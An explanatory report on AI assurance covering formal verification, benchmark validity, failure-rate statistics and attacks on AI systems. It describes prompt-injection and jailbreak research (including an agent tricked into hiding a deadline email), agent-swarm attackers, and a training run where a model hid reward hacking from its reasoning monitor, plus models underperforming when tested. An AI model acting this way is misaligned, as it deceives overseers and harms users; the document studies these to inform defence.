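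The fall in costs does not extend to specifications. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and Anthropic could use a program to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's standard library. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small neural networks that language models write from a specification, gives the example of an outdated tax schedule. A network that uses the old rates is as easy to certify as one that uses the current rates.

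A specification can also leave something out, as the vacuum cleaner's did. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Such gaps could matter more if developers use proofs to train AI. A model in training sometimes learns to pass the tests without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) argues that this is much harder with proofs, because a proof has to cover every case, not only those in a test. Requiring proofs would stop a model from writing code that works only on the tests, but the model could still return an empty list if the specification allowed it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions.

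### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to go beyond software and prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
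- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

For an AI system that controls large batteries on a power grid, the world model would describe how supply, demand and the state of the grid change when a battery charges or discharges. The specification might allow the system to raise the annual chance of a blackout by no more than one in 100,000. Ammann describes specifications of this type, which limit the probability of harm relative to the system doing nothing.

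For the proof, the verifier might look for a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. The ball loses energy until it stops at the bottom. If engineers can define a similar quantity for the grid and show that it always falls under the AI's control, the grid must settle into a stable state. Finding this quantity can be very hard, but checking it is much easier, so AI can do the searching and people need to trust only the program that does the checking.

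### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection to the proposal is that its guarantee applies to the model and not to the world. The chance of harm has an upper limit of roughly:

*chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model is wrong*

Suppose the proof limits the first term to one in a million, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total is then slightly over 1%. A better proof that reduced the first term to one in a billion would make almost no difference. The overall guarantee depends almost entirely on whether the model is right, which no proof can establish.

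This problem is most serious when an AI system deals with people. Engineers understand the physics of a power line well, but an assistant that writes software, gives medical advice and negotiates contracts affects millions of people, who change their behaviour in response, and some of them will try to misuse it. A world model would have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The specification would have to define harm in all these settings, and even people who share the same goals often disagree about what counts as harm.

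Supporters can reply that a model does not need to predict exactly what will happen. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory projects in its programme aim for models that cover a range of possible behaviours, including cases where nobody can give a probability. A proof would then hold for anything within that range. The difficulty is the same as in the small network, where widening the range of inputs made the bounds too loose to prove anything. For example, if the model allows electricity demand to double within a second, probably no controller can be proved safe.

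Another reply is to watch for errors while the system runs. Ammann proposes monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the model, and simpler backup controllers that can take over from the main one. This would reduce the harm from a wrong model if the error becomes visible in time and the backup is safe. It suits a power grid better than an AI system that publishes dangerous information, because nobody can take the information back.

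Engineers also certify aircraft and bridges with imperfect models, and few people object. The replies are fairly convincing for systems with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, where an imperfect guarantee is better than none. They are much weaker for general-purpose AI, which causes most of the concern about severe risks. Society could in principle use powerful AI only in narrow roles with guarantees, but developers would have to accept that restriction while their competitors sold unrestricted systems.

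### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's research agency ARIA has put this approach into practice with a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, averaging about £17 million a year. Dalrymple was its first director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

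The plan had three parts, covering tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and uses in areas such as energy and supply chains. ARIA (2024) began with £3.5 million for the tools. The largest single award was to be £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for one organisation to do all the machine learning research. ARIA (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025.

ARIA cancelled that award the following month. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. The change wasted little money, since ARIA had paid at most five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals.

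In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. The programme had started from the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In that case, a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

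These were reasonable responses to events, but they changed what the £59 million pays for. The original programme was safety research in the narrow sense. Much of the current work would make software more secure whether or not the threat came from AI. Counting the whole budget as research on guaranteed safe AI therefore overestimates how much that approach receives.

Results so far are mostly theory, tools and preparation. In the project ARIA features on its website, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. HASH is still building and testing systems with industrial partners. For cybersecurity, ARIA asked applicants in 2026 to propose the most ambitious security-critical systems they could verify with current AI, and it was still accepting proposals in September.

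In 2025, Dalrymple suggested a firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a candidate for formal verification. These systems increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack. Verifying a firewall is more realistic than verifying the grid behind it, because a firewall handles digital messages whose format engineers can define exactly. A proof could show that the firewall never lets through a message that breaks its rules.

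## Testing whether a system does what people want

When nobody can write a precise specification, developers try a system on examples and judge the results. Validity here requires both that the system pursue the right goal and that the test measure what its designers say it measures. The imagined hospital system whose dose limit was wrong for children pursued the wrong goal. If its makers tested it only on adults, it would pass, but the test would be invalid too.

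### What a maths benchmark measures

People usually read a benchmark score to learn something broader, such as whether the model reasons well or is safe. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for the broader claim. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models.

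The worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and a program checks whether it matches the correct answer exactly.

In an invented problem of this type, Mia buys three packs of 12 pens and gives away seven, and the model must work out how many she has left. If it answers 29, it may have reasoned correctly, or it may have seen the problem during training. A wrong answer could come from bad reasoning, misreading the question or a slip in multiplying 3 by 12. GSM8K's designers gave their own model a calculator to avoid such arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 3 × 12 − 7, for the scoring program to calculate.

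When other researchers wrote new problems similar to GSM8K's, models scored significantly lower on them, probably because the originals were in their training data. The validity of a score also depends on what it is used to show. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

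Sometimes a test score is not evidence that a system can do the tasks being tested. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents.

### Defects in 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with keywords, then used a language model to cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The table shows how many of the 445 followed some basic practices.

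| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Chooses at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that did exist, Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% as contested. They found this especially common in alignment benchmarks, which may be meant to measure something like "harmlessness". Two safety benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently even when both are scored correctly.

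The lack of statistics is easier to fix. Suppose one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 83%. If their errors are independent, the three-point difference has a standard error of about four points, so the second model may have scored higher by chance.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose test items that represent the whole subject. If they reuse old data, they should explain its weaknesses. They should check whether models have already seen the questions and keep some questions back. They should also report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain why the score supports the claim. Most of these steps cost little compared with building a benchmark, so a funder could reasonably make them a condition of a grant.

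The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential. Most articles were judged by only one expert, and when two experts judged the same article, they agreed only moderately. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the shortage of statistical tests is too large to be explained by disagreements between reviewers.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

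Even a valid test can miss failures that seldom happen. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A lower confidence level requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact formula to systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

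| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 10 |

A developer who runs 30,000 trials without a failure could claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but ten million uses could still produce anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

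In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research laboratory, calculates how far a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Kaur compares a system that gives harmful answers at a certain rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds that the tested system is the worse one by a factor of ten. If it is 0.1%, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give the worse system a 44% chance after 520 clean prompts.

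For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that anyone who wants to rule out rare catastrophic ones should look for other evidence instead of a longer benchmark.

A more revealing test can also replace many ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. A single attempt that brings out no harmful behaviour then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a funder may gain more from research on better tests than from paying to run existing ones longer.

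### When the trials do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Neither is likely for a chatbot. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 trials without a failure, all in English, but a tenth of real use is in other languages, where the system fails once in 100 uses. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit given by the rule, and more English trials would not reveal the problem.

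Developers can also underestimate the possible failure rate by counting repeated trials as new ones. If the 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations, each reworded 100 times, and rewording never changes the outcome, the developer really has 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Similarly, if developers fix every failure they find and rerun the same trials, a clean result shows that the fixes worked on those cases, but developers need new cases to estimate the remaining failure rate.

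*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical limits on what AI agents can do in several steps and warns against treating these limits as unconditional claims of safety. They hold only if the test conditions carry over to real use, and audits do not check this assumption.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur notes that models can then deliberately underperform, in which case thousands of trials may show only how the model behaves under observation. Developers now look for this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it in the assessment of chemical and biological risks.

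### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can do a task, but a hospital or a bank needs to know whether it will do the task every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

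The researchers, at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a single answer was right, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
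| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable because one error fails a family of 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, its score would have dropped from 97.8% to about 70%. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. A tester can find such errors more easily than random ones, if the test includes a question that triggers them.

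In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong. A benchmark with only one version of the question could have made the models look either very weak or nearly perfect, depending on which version it used.

Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent it. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on the family of mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on the vision family fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A company therefore cannot count on more computing per question to make a model read charts or photographs reliably.

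These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the test is harder for models than ordinary easy questions would be. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on one try, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. The family scores also count refusals as errors. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

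### When a measure becomes a target

A test can also stop being valid if developers use it to train the system. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch the shortcuts known as reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning.

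*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on a model that learned to write less about shortcuts but did not take fewer of them. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with the signs of hacking. It would have mentioned 89 of them in its written reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. A monitor that relied on this reasoning would have recorded a 10% improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement, even though shortcuts had increased by 26%.

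The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, so the penalty could not depend on it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first one.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The usual remedy is to keep some measures out of training. Google does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. Even a private test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers will want to fix the failures it reveals, and after enough rounds of fixing, the system will have adapted to the test.

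Funders can create the same problem. A funder who paid a laboratory for each percentage-point drop in admitted shortcuts would have rewarded Google's accident. It would be safer to pay for the work and have someone else measure the results with a test the laboratory has not seen.

### What testing costs

Repeated, realistic tests are expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* collected these costs in April 2026:

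| Evaluation | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent doing general assistant tasks | Up to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, eight times | As above, to measure consistency | About $320,000 |

The leaderboard's 21,730 attempts cost $40,000, or just under $2 each. At that price, the 30,000 trials without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would cost about $55,000. At PaperBench's price of $475 per paper, the same number of trials would cost about $14 million. Testers can therefore afford to test short tasks enough to make strong statistical claims about them, but not the long, realistic tasks that agents increasingly do.

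Researchers have found ways to make simple benchmarks much cheaper to run. One project cut a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about 2%. That is good enough for ranking models but of little use for finding rare failures, because a model could pass all 100 questions and still fail 3% of the time. For agent benchmarks, the best methods reduce costs only by a factor of two to three and a half.

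These sums are small for a developer that spends $50 million or more on training a model, but a university group may be unable to afford them. Testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost over $150,000. Much of the money also pays for repeated work, because a developer, a university and an auditor may all run the same benchmark on the same model and publish only a final score. If they shared their full records, later researchers could use them to study new questions instead of repeating old runs. A funder could require this sharing at almost no cost.

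Testing AI models early costs more than waiting for prices to fall, but it gives governments and companies time to prepare. Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that models often perform better with more computing power, so finding out what they can do at their best costs millions of dollars a year. The cost of reaching a given level of performance then falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so an ability that only a well-funded tester can bring out this year may soon be cheap for anyone to use.

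### Who pays, and why demand is growing

Developers run many of the tests themselves. Government institutes such as AISI, whose budget was counted earlier, also test models, as do outside evaluators, some of which are non-profits that depend on grants. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers independent testing for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and manipulation.

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. The governor signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first such state law. The audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature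 had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Until now, such laws have mostly required companies to describe how they manage risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the audits as a move towards making companies show that their methods work. That should increase demand for testers, who are already scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has about a year and a half from the law's adoption to build the expertise and infrastructure the audits need.

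The developer has to hire the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. The law limits this by barring each from having a financial interest in the other. It also requires the developer to publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Fines are a weaker incentive because they reach only $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

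A more basic limitation is that the audits may never examine validity. The NYU Stern Center describes their purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a company's standard requires 500 clean answers before it releases a model. The auditor can confirm that the company collected all 500, but a failure rate of 0.6% would still be plausible, and the answers might all be in English. Crowell & Moring describes the audits more broadly, as examining a model's risks and the measures against them. If auditors interpret the law that way, they could question whether the tests measure the right thing.

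### Paying to check the tests themselves

A few grants pay directly for research on validity. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Companies and governments judge biological risk largely by benchmark scores. Turner's team wants to know how well those scores predict what a person can do with a model, since someone may get correct answers about a laboratory method from a chatbot and still be unable to carry it out.

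The team plans to recruit about 150 biology students and assign them at random to use either a frontier AI model or only a web search. The students will write or correct instructions for laboratory procedures. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score the instructions and then try to follow them in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines. The grant also covers research on removing dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful.

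The same $3.4 million would pay for running the nine-benchmark agent leaderboard 85 times. More runs would give more precise scores, but they could not show whether a high score means that a novice can do more in a laboratory. Developers may be restricting models that pose little danger if the scores overstate what novices can do, or releasing models that they should restrict if the scores understate it.

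The study may still miss a moderate effect. If each student writes one set of instructions and 30% of the sets from the web-search group work, a study with 75 students in each group would have a good chance of detecting an increase only if the AI group's success rate reached about 52%. Giving each student several tasks would help. The study also compares only one model with a web search. To learn how ability changes as benchmark scores rise, the team would need to test several models with different scores.

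## Testing and defending AI systems against attack

Ordinary testing estimates how often a system fails in normal use. An attacker instead looks for inputs that make it fail. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million. Few users would come across such a prompt, but anyone who found one could use it repeatedly and post it online.

Unlike natural hazards, attackers also adapt to defences. A person who knows how a defence works can look for something it does not cover. The 3/*n* rule does not help here, because an attacker chooses inputs unlike those in the test. A convincing security test needs someone trying to beat that particular defence.

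### The main types of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Changes an input slightly so that the model misreads it | A car's software mistakes a stop sign for another sign |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that it gets past the model's safeguards | A chatbot gives harmful instructions |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read | An assistant deletes its user's messages |
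| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data used for training | The model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears |
| Theft of model weights | Copies the numbers that training produced | The thief runs the model without its owner's safeguards |

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Prompt injection has become more important as companies give AI agents access to email, files and payments, because an attacker who fools an agent can make it take actions as well as produce text.

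Data poisoning is expensive to study. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a rigorous experiment requires training a model from scratch twice, once with the poisoned data and once without, and that a single run for a large model can cost millions of dollars. Protecting weights mostly requires conventional computer security, such as controlling who can access the servers. Weight theft is the one failure in the table that an owner cannot repair afterwards, because a thief can keep copies and retrain them to remove any remaining safeguards.

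### Thousands of papers on adversarial examples

Adversarial examples have the longest research history of these attacks in modern AI. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different pictures, so the problem was not limited to one model.

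Many researchers then proposed defences, and others broke them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Attack programs usually calculate which small changes to an image would increase the model's error. Seven of the defences disrupted that calculation without removing the errors, so they looked strong against standard attacks, but attackers who understood how they worked could get around them.

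Researchers responded by starting to test defences against attackers who adapt. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past 13 more published defences whose developers had tried to run such tests. Each defence needed its own method of attack, which makes good testing slow and hard to automate.

The number of papers kept growing. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a public list of them, which had more than 1,000 entries according to Carlini (2018), a page last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, an average of roughly 2,000 new papers a year. Yet Rando and colleagues consider the problem largely unsolved even in its simplest version, where the attacker may change each pixel by only about 3% of its range.

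The number of papers can rise quickly without any gain in security. If one team publishes a defence, a second breaks it, the first repairs it and a third breaks the repair, the count rises by four even though no defence works. A funder would learn more from the share of defences that still hold after a few years of serious attack, or from how much effort it takes to break them. This caution also applies to the counts of safety papers described earlier, in which adversarial robustness was one of the largest subfields.

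Papers that broke defences saved engineers from relying on them and taught the field how to test. Researchers disagree about why the other papers did not achieve more. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most defence papers studied abstract games with no link to a real security problem. On that view, even successful defences would have protected few people. Rando and colleagues see a different danger in current research on language models, where goals such as preventing "harmful" answers are so loosely defined that nobody can measure progress. They would keep some well-defined problems, even artificial ones, for scientific work and judge research on real threats separately.

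Others reply that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true for typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. The worst attacks matter more to a funder worried about severe risks, since one success may be enough to cause severe harm.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

The same pattern has appeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked the defences with programs that repeatedly tried an attack and used the result to improve it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

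The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They raised the attack success rate from a reported 2% to 96% against a defence that trains a model on known attacks, and from as low as 1% to above 95% against one that marks the text the model should trust. A third defence relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Both people and the search program attacked a subset of the cases. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

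Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested only whether a defence could be broken. Their results do not show how much an attack would cost, and a defence that makes attacks ten times as expensive may still be worth buying. The researchers acknowledge that filters that failed the test can still stop careless attackers.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

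The participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can keep trying, and if attempts are independent, even a 0.5% success rate gives them a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The competition's results fit this fairly well, because successes on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including exactly what the agent had already done, but they could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

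The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack. This figure excludes the organisers' time and the cost of running the models, but it suggests that a funder can buy a lot of adversarial testing for the price of a small research grant.

Newer models resist most of the attacks from that competition, and fewer than 1% of them succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker, built at Google DeepMind to find out whether the problem was solved. It consists of 16 AI agents that share notes and have up to 320 attempts between them. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

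| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure until the researchers used a more capable attacker and let it run longer. A company that buys a defence this year will therefore have to test it again when attackers get better models, even if the defence has not changed, which makes security a recurring cost.

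The results probably overstate the danger to Google's customers. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and the attacker's goal was usually something harmless, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model might refuse a plainly malicious action. In a smaller experiment on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on, the new attacker succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

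Protections outside the model may be a more promising investment than those within it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at making a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through, and it was tested against 15,000 attacks.

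Checking for a leaked password works well because a program can search for known text, and engineers may even be able to prove the program correct. Like formal verification, outside protections are most useful where an engineer can state exactly what information must not leak or what an agent must not do.

### Using AI to secure other software

Work on AI and security can also mean using AI to find flaws in browsers, operating systems and websites. This reduces harm from AI when attackers use AI too, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from being fooled. Most of it is mitigation spending, and a funder should keep it separate from research on securing AI systems.

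The largest example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at hacking, and the organisations were to use it to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and announced that about 150 more organisations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

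Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated, according to Anthropic's figures as quoted by longform.social. More than a third of the reports that experts spent time checking were therefore wrong or less serious than the model had estimated.

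Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of only 97 fixes, or 6%, according to its dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), criticised the company for withholding details and expecting people to trust it. Timing explains part of the low figure. Anthropic notes that the software industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and only 45 had passed since the project's launch. Even so, an open-source project run by a few volunteers may struggle to handle dozens of serious reports at once.

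### How much did Mythos Preview add?

The number of flaws found does not measure how much better the new model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

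The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen, because Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If a company searches three times as much code, it may find three times as many flaws with the same tool.

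The file-transfer program curl was a harder test because experts and several AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious a flaw was. Those advantages could still save a lot of money by reducing the time experts spend checking reports.

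Nobody published how much each organisation spent on the search, so funders cannot calculate the cost per flaw or tell whether another $100 million would find many more flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The effort required for repairs became obvious in October, when AI-assisted audits found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. An attacker could combine them to take control of a server without a password. PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

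Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws before the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). One of the underlying bugs was about ten years old. Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said frontier models had made it much easier to turn that bug into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

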